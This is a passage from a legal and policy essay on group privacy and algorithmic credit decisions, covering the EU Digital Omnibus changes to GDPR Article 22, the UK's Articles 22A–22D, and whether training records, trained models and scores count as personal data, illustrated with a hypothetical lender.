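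Stigma can occur without anyone scoring an individual. Vedder (2018), in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, imagines a study finding that people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier have a high risk of an incurable disease. Mary, who owns both, reads about it in a journal and is frightened. Nobody has processed her data, so she has no data protection right to invoke. Patients in many countries have a right not to know the incidental results of medical tests, and Vedder asks whether people need similar protection from group profiles. However, people can stigmatise a group only if they can recognise its members. They can recognise the residents of a poor district, but hardly anyone can tell who applied for a loan after midnight, so most algorithmic groups face little risk of stigma.

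Full compliance with the GDPR would leave exclusion almost unchanged. Compliance alone would not lower the number of good payers the lender refuses below 880, and if other lenders find the same pattern, they may all refuse the same people. *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) similarly warns that companies may use pooled data to charge some communities more than others, which can deepen social divisions even if no seller intends it.

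According to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, an organisation gains power over people as soon as it has a model that it could use on nearly anyone. People therefore lose bargaining power before there is any score to challenge. A job applicant who objects to the model may have to give up on the job. Members of an algorithmic group cannot find one another, so they cannot organise as workers do when they form a union to face a powerful employer. Competition offsets some of this power, since a borrower can try a lender with a different model, but it helps less if all lenders buy scores from the same supplier.

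Individual rights could reduce manipulation more than the other harms. In the Article 29 Working Party's view, a company already breaches the GDPR's fairness principle if it uses predictions of financial distress to sell people expensive credit. But rights over one's own data do not help people whom nobody targeted, such as voters who live with the result of an election in which a campaign manipulated others. The harm to them would be collective in the fullest sense, but its size depends on how many votes such campaigns change.

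These claims rest more on theory than on measurement. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) found that people expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation when organisations used demographic or personality data to make decisions, although they were much less inclined to see such data as private. This supports the idea that harmless-looking data can lead to harm. But the study measured people's expectations, and the harms they expected, such as being stereotyped, fall on individuals.

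### Can a group that does not know it exists hold a right?

Vedder thinks a group defined by profiling cannot itself hold a right to privacy, because it can neither exercise a right nor appoint someone to do so. He therefore intends categorial privacy to protect each member, even though the information refers to the group.

Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, ask whether the law could go further and protect privacy as something that belongs to the group itself rather than to its members. Floridi compares profiling to fishing with a net. A sardine may believe that the net is meant for it, but the fishermen want the whole shoal. On this view, groups are designed by whoever chooses the criteria, not discovered in nature. If a company designs a group and treats it as a unit, the law can treat it as a unit too.

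Mittelstadt applies this idea to groups made by algorithms. People join some groups deliberately, such as trade unions, and belong to others because of a trait, such as an ethnicity or an illness. Algorithmic groups, by contrast, are assembled by outsiders for the outsiders' own purposes. Mittelstadt accepts that such a group cannot act, but argues that a being can deserve moral concern without being able to act. The group would have a right to "inviolate personality", meaning that others should not alter the information that defines it without its knowledge or agreement. The strongest form of this right would give control over profiling, while a more practical form would give only oversight.

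A right-holder need not be able to act, since newborn babies have rights that adults exercise for them. But a baby has a life that can go well or badly, which is hard to say of the group of people with the lender's three traits. If the lender split this group by adding a fourth trait, the group would lose its identity without agreeing to it, but some of its members could now get a loan. A right against such a split would protect the group while denying those members the chance of a loan.

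Most versions of the argument do not require a group to suffer separately from its members. Factory smoke damages only individual lungs, but nobody can keep the air clean by controlling only their own emissions. Similarly, the harm of a profile may consist entirely of refusals, higher prices and humiliations for individuals, yet no individual can prevent it alone. This answers the objection that group harm reduces to harm to members. It also makes a group right unnecessary, because regulation can protect individuals without giving rights to the group, as it does with pollution.

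Individual rights may also cover more than their critics allow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a woman who gives a lender her name and address, from which an AI agent infers her sex and that she lives in a small town. It treats the unrequested inference of a protected trait as unlawful under India's data protection act, because she shared her details only for the loan. No authority has yet tested that argument. A similar reading of European law would protect a person when the group's pattern is applied to her, without any theory of groups. It would not help much against a prediction of default, which loan applicants expect lenders to make.

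People who do not know that they share a problem also need someone to act for them. Mantelero would have data protection authorities and representatives of the affected interests help assess risks before processing starts. Vedder suggests an authority that includes companies, campaign groups, ethicists and lawyers, with powers that extend beyond personal data. Collective lawsuits are another option, though they have legal limits.

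A statistical method could help such a body to find the groups in the first place. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) describes a test that pools individual complaints. It gives each possible group a notional stake of 1 and updates the stake after every complaint, multiplying it by

1 + λ(*X* − *βμ*).

Here *X* is 1 if the person complaining belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, *μ* is the share of complaints normally expected from the group, *β* is the excess the body will tolerate, and λ is the size of the bet. The stake tends to grow only if the group complains more than the body will tolerate. With *N* possible groups, the body flags a group when its stake reaches *N*/α, which keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group at or below α.

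With three traits (eight groups) and an α of 5%, the stake has to reach 160. With twenty traits, it has to reach about 21 million. This takes only about 3.3 times as many complaints from the same pattern of harm, because the stake grows by multiplication. Complainants don't need to know which group they are in. But the body must choose the traits in advance and record them for everyone who complains, and people complain only if they suspect something is wrong.

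After the body finds a group, it still has to decide what to ask for. If the lender raised its threshold to 13%, all 1,000 applicants could get a loan, but the lender would lose money on them. If the lender collected more data about each applicant, only the safer ones would benefit, but all 1,000 would give up more privacy.

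## The view that statistical decisions are legitimate and the rules too strict

Some people think the 1,000 applicants have no grievance that the law should remedy. The lender's statistics are sound, its threshold follows from its costs, and it treats everyone with the three traits alike. They think European law is stricter for the lender's software than for a loan officer who would decide on weaker grounds, and that legislators should make it easier to automate decisions.

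### All judgement generalises

Schauer (2003), an American legal philosopher, defends such decisions in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. He starts with everyday statements such as "bulldogs have bad hips". Most bulldogs may have good hips, but the statement is informative if bulldogs have hip trouble more often than other dogs. The lender's pattern has the same form, since most people with the three traits repay. Schauer considers a generalisation spurious only if the trait and the outcome are statistically unrelated.

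Schauer argues that individual assessment, the obvious alternative to statistical decisions, consists of generalisations too. American airline pilots once had to retire at 60, although many pilots of that age fly safely. A regulator could test every pilot instead, but a test result predicts how a pilot will fly only because similar results predicted how other pilots flew. The tests cost more than an age limit and may be more accurate, but they are still statistical evidence. A loan officer who distrusts a gap in someone's work history is likewise generalising from earlier borrowers, without having counted them.

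Schauer also sees some value in rules that ignore individual differences, because they treat people alike and limit the discretion of officials who may be careless or biased. But he accepts that some accurate generalisations do too much harm. Officials who are allowed to consider ethnicity tend to give it more weight than the statistics justify, and the burden falls on people who already face a lot of suspicion.

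The argument refutes the claim that judging someone by how others behaved is wrong in itself, since nobody could lend money without doing so. It does not show that every sound generalisation is good enough. If checking payslips would take little effort and would distinguish many of the 880 good payers from the 120 defaulters, the fact that payslips are also statistical evidence does not excuse the lender from asking for them.

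### Models compared with human deciders

Human decision-makers also rely on impressions of groups, and those impressions are often bad. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each CV a name that Americans associate with white or black people. The CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks.

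Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared a model with judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used more than 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained the model to predict missed court dates from the charge and the defendant's record and age, then tested it on cases not used in training.

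They had the same problem as the lender, because no one can check whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. They got round it by comparing strict and lenient judges who heard similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and used the model to select more of them for jail until its jailing rate matched that of the strict judges. Jailing the defendants it selected would have prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' extra detentions did. In a simulation of the whole system, using the model reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates.

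Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked among the riskiest 1%. More than half of those released failed to appear, so the judges were probably not making good use of information the model lacked. Still, the model's gains are simulated, and judges may have had other aims, such as keeping a parent at home.

Evidence from lending also supports this view. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomised experiment by an American car lender. Loans assessed by software earned 10.2% more profit than those assessed by human underwriters, largely because fewer borrowers defaulted. However, profit is the lender's measure of success, and it does not count the creditworthy applicants whom either method rejected.

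Models do not always predict better than people. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, with people recruited online. Each participant judged 50 of 1,000 Florida defendants from short descriptions. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 20 participants was right 67% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. The participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. When Lin and colleagues (2020) withheld that feedback in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, people did worse than the algorithms. A lender therefore needs evidence of how accurate its own model and its own staff are.

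Models are also easier to audit than people. An auditor could rerun the lender's model on the 1,000 applications with the type of phone changed and count how many scores fell below 8%, but could not run the same test on a loan officer. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. They add that it holds only if the law makes organisations keep their training data and record what they trained the model to predict. The argument therefore supports both looser rules on automated decisions and stricter rules on record-keeping.

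Adding a human reviewer can waste a model's advantage. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied Kentucky, which from 2011 required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. Releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Article 22 gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer, since doing so can take a decision outside its scope. If reviewers make decisions worse on average, this incentive is a drawback of the rule.

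### The Commission's rewording of Article 22

The Commission took up part of this case when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's version would instead let a significant decision rest solely on automated processing, but "only where" one of the same three conditions holds. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this as a change from a right to a provision that sets out when automated decisions are permitted.

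On its own, this change is smaller than it looks, because "only where" still forbids every decision outside the three conditions and the Commission kept the right to human intervention and the other safeguards. But courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they would have less reason to do so if the article no longer mentioned a right.

The contract exception would change more. Today a controller may automate a decision that is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract, and lawyers disagree about whether the decision itself or its automation must be necessary. A lender always has to decide whether to lend before making a loan contract, but it could hire more loan officers instead of automating that decision. On the Article 29 Working Party's stricter reading, that alternative could rule out the exception.

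The Commission would settle the question in the lender's favour. Under its text, a decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by automated means. The lender would no longer have to show that human reviewers could not cope with 1,000 applications. Almost any consumer lender or insurer, and probably many employers, could use the exception. An applicant could still ask for a human to intervene, but only after being refused.

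### From the Commission's text to the Council's

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have been less willing to change Article 22, and their draft of 20 February 2026 left it unchanged. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making" and describes the Commission's proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

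In April the Council's presidency, then held by Cyprus, brought back a milder version of an amendment. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, the new text kept the right and the prohibition and left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. The presidency moved the point about contracts to recital 38, which explains that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be taken without automation.

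The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, follows the same plan. Recital 38 now opens with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported. Article 22 itself no longer contains the Commission's "regardless" clause. The Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, keeps this solution.

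The Council's wording may cause a new difficulty. The GDPR now allows a solely automated decision if the *decision* is necessary for the contract. The May and June drafts forbid such decisions "unless such processing" is necessary for it. Read literally, this means the automated processing itself must be necessary, which is the strict test that recital 38 rejects. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them as its articles do, so a court could follow the article and rule against the lender.

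The Council did not adopt the June draft. *Digital Omnibus* (AAVIT, 2026), an industry association's update, reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. Germany then proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit bodies and individuals from the GDPR, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The member states agreed on their mandate on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

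The October mandate most probably treats Article 22 as the June draft did, keeping the right, the prohibition and the three exceptions, and leaving the contract point to recital 38. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists changes on sensitive data, AI training, cookies and incident reports, but none to Article 22. This evidence is indirect, because a short summary could omit a change and governments did revise other parts of the June draft. If the June approach stands, the lender would have a better argument for automating its refusals than it has today, but not the certainty that the Commission offered.

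Supporters of reform are disappointed. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, June 2026) argued that much of what remained of the reforms had moved into recitals and into guidance from the EDPB, whose mandate the Council would expand. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' organisation, also objected in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplifying the GDPR.

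The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, published in June, largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The two members in charge disagree about the whole project. Ströbele Romero quotes Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, as ruling out compromises on data protection, and Aura Salla, from the centre-right, as calling for real deregulation. In October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament can't start negotiating with the Council and the Commission until it settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. The present Article 22 applies until the three institutions agree.

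### The other proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus would change much more of the GDPR than Article 22. The table compares the Commission's proposals with the Council's position, using the June draft except where reports on the October mandate give later information.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data are not personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person | Keeps the present definition, but adds an article on when pseudonymised data stop being personal for a recipient |
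| Reuse for research and statistics | Counts as compatible with the original purpose, without a separate test | Agrees |
| Scientific research | A broad definition that includes research for commercial ends | Requires independent research with verifiable results |
| Special category data in AI | A new exception, with safeguards, for developing and operating AI | Limits the exception to data that are present incidentally and residually |
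| Biometric identity checks | Allowed if the person has sole control of the data or of the means to check them | Adds that the check must be strictly necessary |
| Access requests | The controller may refuse or charge if someone uses the right for purposes other than data protection | The controller must demonstrate an abusive intention |
| Privacy notices | A new exemption for simple, low-risk relationships, but not for automated decisions under Article 22 | A narrower exemption, with the same exclusion |
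| Data breaches | Report only high-risk breaches, within 96 hours | Agrees, but with national reporting points instead of one for the EU |
| Risk assessments | One EU list of processing that needs an assessment, which the Commission adopts | One EU list, which the EDPB publishes |
| Cookies | Moves the rules on personal data into the GDPR | Keeps them in the *ePrivacy Directive*, with more exceptions to consent |
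| Legal ground for AI | A new article on legitimate interests | Dropped in April, restored in October |

The change on statistics could help a lender train a model on old customer records, because the lender would not have to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The change would not help the lender score applicants.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition of personal data in a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council's presidency considered the opinion before drafting its April text, which kept the existing definition and the prohibition in Article 22. The EDPB was already committed, through the Working Party's guidelines, to a stricter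 reading of the rules on automated decisions than the Commission's.

The proposed limits on access requests matter to applicants who want to know why a lender refused them. Suppose one of the 1,000 asks for her data because she is considering suing. Under the Commission's text, the lender could argue that she is pursuing a purpose other than data protection, and it would face a lower standard of proof for showing that her request is excessive. The Council's drafts require the lender to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal to claim compensation. But they also treat a request as abusive if it aims to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a lender could try to use against someone preparing a case. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's October announcement leaves open how far controllers could go in refusing requests.

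The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, under which companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The presidency removed it in April. Regulators already accept legitimate interests as a ground for AI, so the presidency thought the article added no certainty. It also thought that an article about one technology would break with the GDPR's technological neutrality, and that naming one legal ground might suggest that it ranks above the others. Finally, it thought the unconditional right to object in the Commission's text would be hard to apply to AI models.

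Governments put the clause back in October as Article 88bis. noyb, an Austrian organisation that brings data protection cases, calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). It argues that companies' interests would generally prevail over people's rights and that the clause's safeguards repeat existing duties. On KIberblick's milder reading, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object under Article 21. noyb is right that repeating existing duties adds no protection, but whether companies would generally prevail depends on how regulators and courts weigh those interests.

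The clause would probably change little for the lender, which can already argue that it has a legitimate interest in training a model on its own loan records. The clause also covers the operation of AI, so the lender could cite it when scoring new applicants, but Article 22 would still govern refusals without meaningful human involvement. The clause would mainly benefit companies that train models on data from people who have never dealt with them.

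### The British alternative

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, has gone further than the Commission proposes. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.
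- Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use special category data. They require explicit consent, or else a substantial public interest together with a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant automated decisions. The controller must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
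- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, and on the safeguards.

A British lender whose model uses no special category data therefore doesn't need to fit its refusals into one of three exceptions. It can rely on an ordinary legitimate interest, provided that applicants' interests do not outweigh it, and doesn't have to show that the automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. The Commission, by contrast, would keep all three exceptions and only make the contract exception easier to meet. British ministers can adjust the boundaries of the rule without a new act of Parliament, which helps the law keep up with technology but makes protection depend more on which government is in office.

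The British rules have one advantage for applicants over a prohibition that organisations avoid by adding a token reviewer. A lender that openly automates a decision has to tell applicants about it and offer them a way to challenge it. The European Commission still renewed its finding in December 2025, after the reform, that British law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's, so data can continue to flow freely to Britain.

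But the British approach corrects mistakes only for people who complain. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants contest their refusals, at least 860 good payers remain without a loan, even if every review is perfect and the lender has complied with every article.

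## Whether a learned pattern is personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. The lender holds 100,000 records of past loans, a model that contains the 12% default rate, and a score for each new applicant. How far the GDPR protects past borrowers and new applicants depends on which of these count as personal data, and whose.

### The training records

A loan record relates to the borrower, so it is personal data if she is identifiable. Under a recital of the GDPR, a controller should consider every means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify her, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If nobody could reasonably identify the borrower, the record is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

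Deleting the names is often not enough. Dalla Corte (2019), in *Scoping personal data*, explains that ordinary traits can narrow down a group until only one person is left. With three yes-or-no traits, 2,000 of the lender's borrowers look the same. Twenty such traits allow 1,048,576 combinations. If the 100,000 borrowers were spread over these at random, the chance that a given borrower shared her combination with nobody else would be

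(1 − 1/1,048,576)^99,999 ≈ 0.91.

Real traits tend to be correlated, so fewer than 91% of borrowers would be unique. But anyone who knew enough about a unique borrower could find her record and see whether she had defaulted.

Organisations often replace names with codes and keep the key separately, which lawyers call pseudonymisation. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice considered whether such data are personal for a recipient who does not have the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) reports that 2,855 people sent in 23,822 comments. The SRB gave each comment a random code and passed 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not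 match the codes to names. Some participants complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release from the Court, explains that coding can stop a recipient from identifying people, and that the data are then not personal for that recipient. The Court rejected the European Data Protection Supervisor's argument that coded data are personal for everyone as long as somebody has the key. But it agreed with the Supervisor that SRB's duty to inform people depended on what SRB itself knew when it collected the comments. SRB could identify the participants, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets "personal data" the same way under the GDPR.

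Suppose the lender sends its records, with codes instead of names, to a company that builds scoring models. The records remain personal data for the lender. On Chiara's reading of the ruling, they are not personal data for the company if the lender's safeguards prevent identification, the company cannot undo those safeguards or identify borrowers by other means, and it does not pass the records to someone who can. If each record had twenty traits, a company that holds other data about the same people would struggle to show that it cannot identify the borrowers.

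If the company only follows the lender's instructions, Chiara thinks a court could judge identifiability from the lender's viewpoint, which would keep the company under the GDPR. If the company reuses the coded records for its own purposes, such as training another model, and cannot identify anyone, it might not need a legal ground for the reuse. The borrowers' main protection would then be the notice they received from the lender. The Commission's proposed definition of personal data, which the Council rejected, was a version of this relative approach.

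### The trained model

A model usually stores numbers instead of records, but those numbers can still reveal information about the people in the training data. The main guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answers questions from the Irish regulator. The EDPB concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case, and they should accept a claim of anonymity only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data from the model itself or obtain it, intentionally or not, through queries.

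Some models fail this test by design, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. A credit model can also keep records by design. A nearest-neighbour model scores an applicant by looking up the most similar past borrowers, so it has to store their data. Other models may leak information that nobody meant them to keep, and researchers have developed several kinds of attack to find out:

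- In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tests whether it was in the training data. Models are often more confident about cases they were trained on.
- In attribute inference, an attacker knows some facts about a person in the training data and uses the model to work out another.
- In model inversion, an attacker works backwards from a model's outputs to the kind of input that produces them, such as a face.
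- In extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce its training data. Language models sometimes do this by accident, which engineers call regurgitation.

The harm from revealing that someone was in a training set depends on what the people in the set have in common. Membership of the lender's training set reveals only that someone once had a loan, but if the set contained only defaulters, it would also reveal that they had defaulted.

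The lender's 12% rate reveals very little about any one borrower. If the lender removed one defaulter, the rate would fall from 240 in 2,000 to 239 in 1,999, or from 12% to 11.96%. An attacker would need to know the outcomes of the other 1,999 borrowers to work out hers from the exact rate. The risk is much greater in small groups. If only three borrowers shared a combination of traits and all three defaulted, anyone who knew that one of them was in the data could infer from the 100% rate that she had defaulted.

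The lender could protect its borrowers further with differential privacy, a technique the EDPB gives as an example of good practice. It adds random noise so that no single person's data can change the result much. If the technique protects each borrower's outcome, then for any published result,

P(result if she defaulted) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result if she repaid),

and the same holds with the two outcomes swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, one borrower's outcome can make a result at most about 1.65 times as likely. The lender could achieve this by adding noise to its count of 240 defaults, and 95% of the time the noise would be no more than six defaults either way. The published rate would then lie between 11.7% and 12.3%, still far above the 8% threshold. The borrowers would have strong mathematical protection, and the lender would refuse the same 1,000 applicants.

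Larger models are harder to assess. The EDPB wants controllers to document how they chose and filtered the training data, how the amount of data compares with the number of parameters, and which attacks they tested. Passing a test shows only that the model resists that attack. A public model may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use. If the lender's documents do not support its claim that the model is anonymous, a regulator can find that the lender has broken its duty as a controller to demonstrate compliance.

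The EDPB acknowledges that developers often design models to make inferences about people outside the training data. But its test of anonymity, like the experts' tests for synthetic data, covers only people in the training data, so a model that passes as anonymous can still be very good at predicting who will default on a loan.

Anonymity can also limit the consequences of unlawful training. Suppose the lender had no legal ground for using its old loan records but made the finished model anonymous. A regulator could still penalise the training, but the EDPB considers that the breach should not make later use of the model unlawful. If the model still contained personal data and another lender bought it, the buyer would have to make reasonable checks on whether the developer had trained it lawfully. This gives developers a reason to protect borrowers' identities, but a borrower whose data they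 took unlawfully may be unable to stop them using what they learned from it.

The EDPB, which supported the Supervisor in *EDPS v SRB*, gave this opinion nine months before the Court ruled in that case. A company that rents a model might now use the ruling to argue that the model is not personal data in its hands, even if the developer could extract records from it. The ruling does not settle the point because it concerned written comments, not models.

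### The score

A score is attached to an identifiable applicant, so it is personal data if it relates to her. The Article 29 Working Party proposed a broad test in 2007, under which information relates to a person through its content, its purpose or its result. As Dalla Corte explains, any one of these is enough. A medical report relates to a patient through its content. Data from a sensor on a delivery van are about the van, but they relate to the driver if her employer uses them to evaluate her work. They can also relate to her if they lead to her being treated differently, even if the effect is small and nobody intended it.

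The applicant's score meets all three criteria. It describes how likely she is to default, the lender produced it to decide on her loan, and it led to a refusal. But two Court of Justice rulings support different answers to whether an assessment of someone is personal data.

The first ruling, known as *YS* (*Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)*, 2014), concerned applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands who wanted to see officials' internal notes analysing their cases. The Court held that an applicant's name, nationality and other details in such a note were personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself was not, as Clover summarises. An applicant cannot check a legal argument and have it corrected the way she can a date of birth. In the Court's view, giving her access to the analysis would serve the openness of public administration more than her privacy.

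Korff (2014) thought the Court was wrong to treat privacy as the only aim of data protection law, and wanted legislators to use the GDPR to correct the ruling. The legislators kept essentially the same definition of personal data.

The Court took a broader view in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, asked for his script after failing an exam. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. According to the Court's press release, personal data can include opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. In a passage quoted by SCL, a British association for technology law, the Court found that the comments met all three criteria because they expressed the examiner's opinion of Nowak's performance, were meant to record that opinion, and could affect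 him. The comments could also be the examiner's personal data.

*Nowak* did not overrule *YS*, but the two are hard to reconcile. An official's analysis of whether someone qualifies for a permit is also about that person, and can affect them more than an exam mark. One possible distinction is that an examiner evaluates a person, while an official interprets the law and applies it to facts about a person. On that view, the lender's score evaluates the applicant's reliability and so is like the examiner's comment. The lender's general reasons for choosing an 8% threshold are not about her. A loan officer's note on how the lending policy applies to her falls in between. The lender could cite *YS* to withhold the note, and she could cite *Nowak* to obtain it.

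### The people who supply the data and the people who are judged

In the model, the 12% figure is a statistic about a group of borrowers, but in the applicant's file it is her score. Dalla Corte makes the same distinction with a neighbourhood's average income, which becomes personal data about a resident only when someone uses it to rate that resident's credit.

| What the lender holds | Is it personal data? | Rights of a past borrower | Rights of a refused applicant |
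|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable loan records | Yes | Over her own record | None |
| Properly anonymised records | No | None | None |
| Model | Only if someone could reasonably obtain borrowers' data from it | Over any of her data in it | None, unless her data are in it too |
| The applicant's score | Yes | None | Over her own score |

The refused applicant's rights extend no further than her score, so she cannot make the lender correct the 12% default rate in the model or show her the 2,000 borrowers' records. Custers points out that people in her position cannot check an inference about themselves without other people's data and the tools used to analyse it. Suppose the lender had wrongly recorded 100 late payments as defaults. The true rate would be 7%, which is below the threshold, so all 1,000 applicants should have received loans. None of them could have found the error by inspecting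 their own data.

A past borrower has rights over her record only while it identifies her. Anonymising the record counts as processing, so the lender needs a legal basis for doing it. Once the data are anonymous, she has no say in how the lender uses them. She might have been willing to let the lender use her data to detect fraud, but not to refuse loans to people who move house often. She may also later be refused a loan because of a pattern her own record helped to establish.

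### "The law of everything"

The lender's pattern might count as personal data if courts interpreted the concept even more broadly. Purtova (2018) warns in *The law of everything* that almost all information could soon be covered. Under the Working Party's test, information can qualify if someone is likely to use it to evaluate or influence a person. Purtova's example is Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where sensors record sound, the movement of visitors and the weather. The city, the police and private companies wanted to use this data to predict and prevent trouble. Purtova argues that even the rainfall figures are personal data, although rainfall is not about anyone, because they belong to a database for influencing visitors' behaviour and the project's partners could probably identify visitors from video or Wi-Fi signals.

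Purtova argues that if any information can affect people, all processing of it should trigger some protection, and does not propose a narrower definition. But the GDPR imposes much the same demanding duties in very different situations. If those duties applied to all information, organisations could not comply and might stop taking the law seriously. Purtova would eventually drop the distinction between personal and other data and adjust the protection to the situation. In *Against Data Fixation*, Purtova and Newell (2025) go further and question whether data are the right thing to regulate, since many digital problems have other causes.

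Dalla Corte thinks the existing definition of personal data has enough limits. If a car insurer charges more in rainy districts, calling a district's rainfall the personal data of every customer would be close to absurd. Under the GDPR, a person need only be identifiable, but the information must actually relate to her, not just be capable of being connected to her. The rainfall becomes personal data only when the insurer combines it with a customer's details to set her premium. This reading fits the wording of the GDPR but is harder to reconcile with the Working Party's phrase "likely to be used". *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023) likewise concludes that the concept is broad but not limitless.

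Others want a narrower concept. Leiser, in *Simplifying Data Protection to Save It*, argues that a definition which covers almost everything "stops doing work". Chiara sees *EDPS v SRB* as a sign that the Court accepts some limits. But the ruling addresses only part of Purtova's argument, because it limits when a person is identifiable but leaves the broad meaning of "relating to" intact. The Court even made the "relating to" condition easier to meet, because a regulator that has established a link through content need not also examine purpose and effect.

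Purtova and Dalla Corte would both treat the 12% as personal data once the lender assigns it to an applicant, so their disagreement matters before then. On the broadest reading, the pattern could already relate to future applicants, because the lender built it to judge them. But the GDPR's individual rights would work badly for it, because if one applicant could have the 12% rate erased, the lender could no longer use it for the other 999. Purtova's idea of a different kind of protection suits such patterns better than a wider definition of personal data.

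## When a score counts as an automated decision

The lender's 12% figure becomes an applicant's personal data once the lender assigns it to her. Article 22 then restricts the lender only if it makes a decision, bases that decision solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her. Otherwise, only the GDPR's general rules on profiling apply. Controllers therefore have good reason to argue that their software only provides advice, that an employee makes the decision, or that the consequences are small.

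### The conditions

The GDPR does not define "decision", but a recital gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The word can also cover less formal acts. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern the EU's law on online platforms, do not rule out that a platform makes a decision about a user when its software selects the posts she sees, especially if this can have serious consequences for her.

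A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status. Rijo's examples are cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is harder to define. A refused loan qualifies, because the recital mentions it, but a higher price may or may not. If the lender accepted all 1,000 applicants but charged them two percentage points more interest, someone who borrows €1,000 for a year would pay about €20 more, and someone with a €200,000 mortgage about €4,000 more a year. Article 22 sets no amount at which the effect becomes significant.

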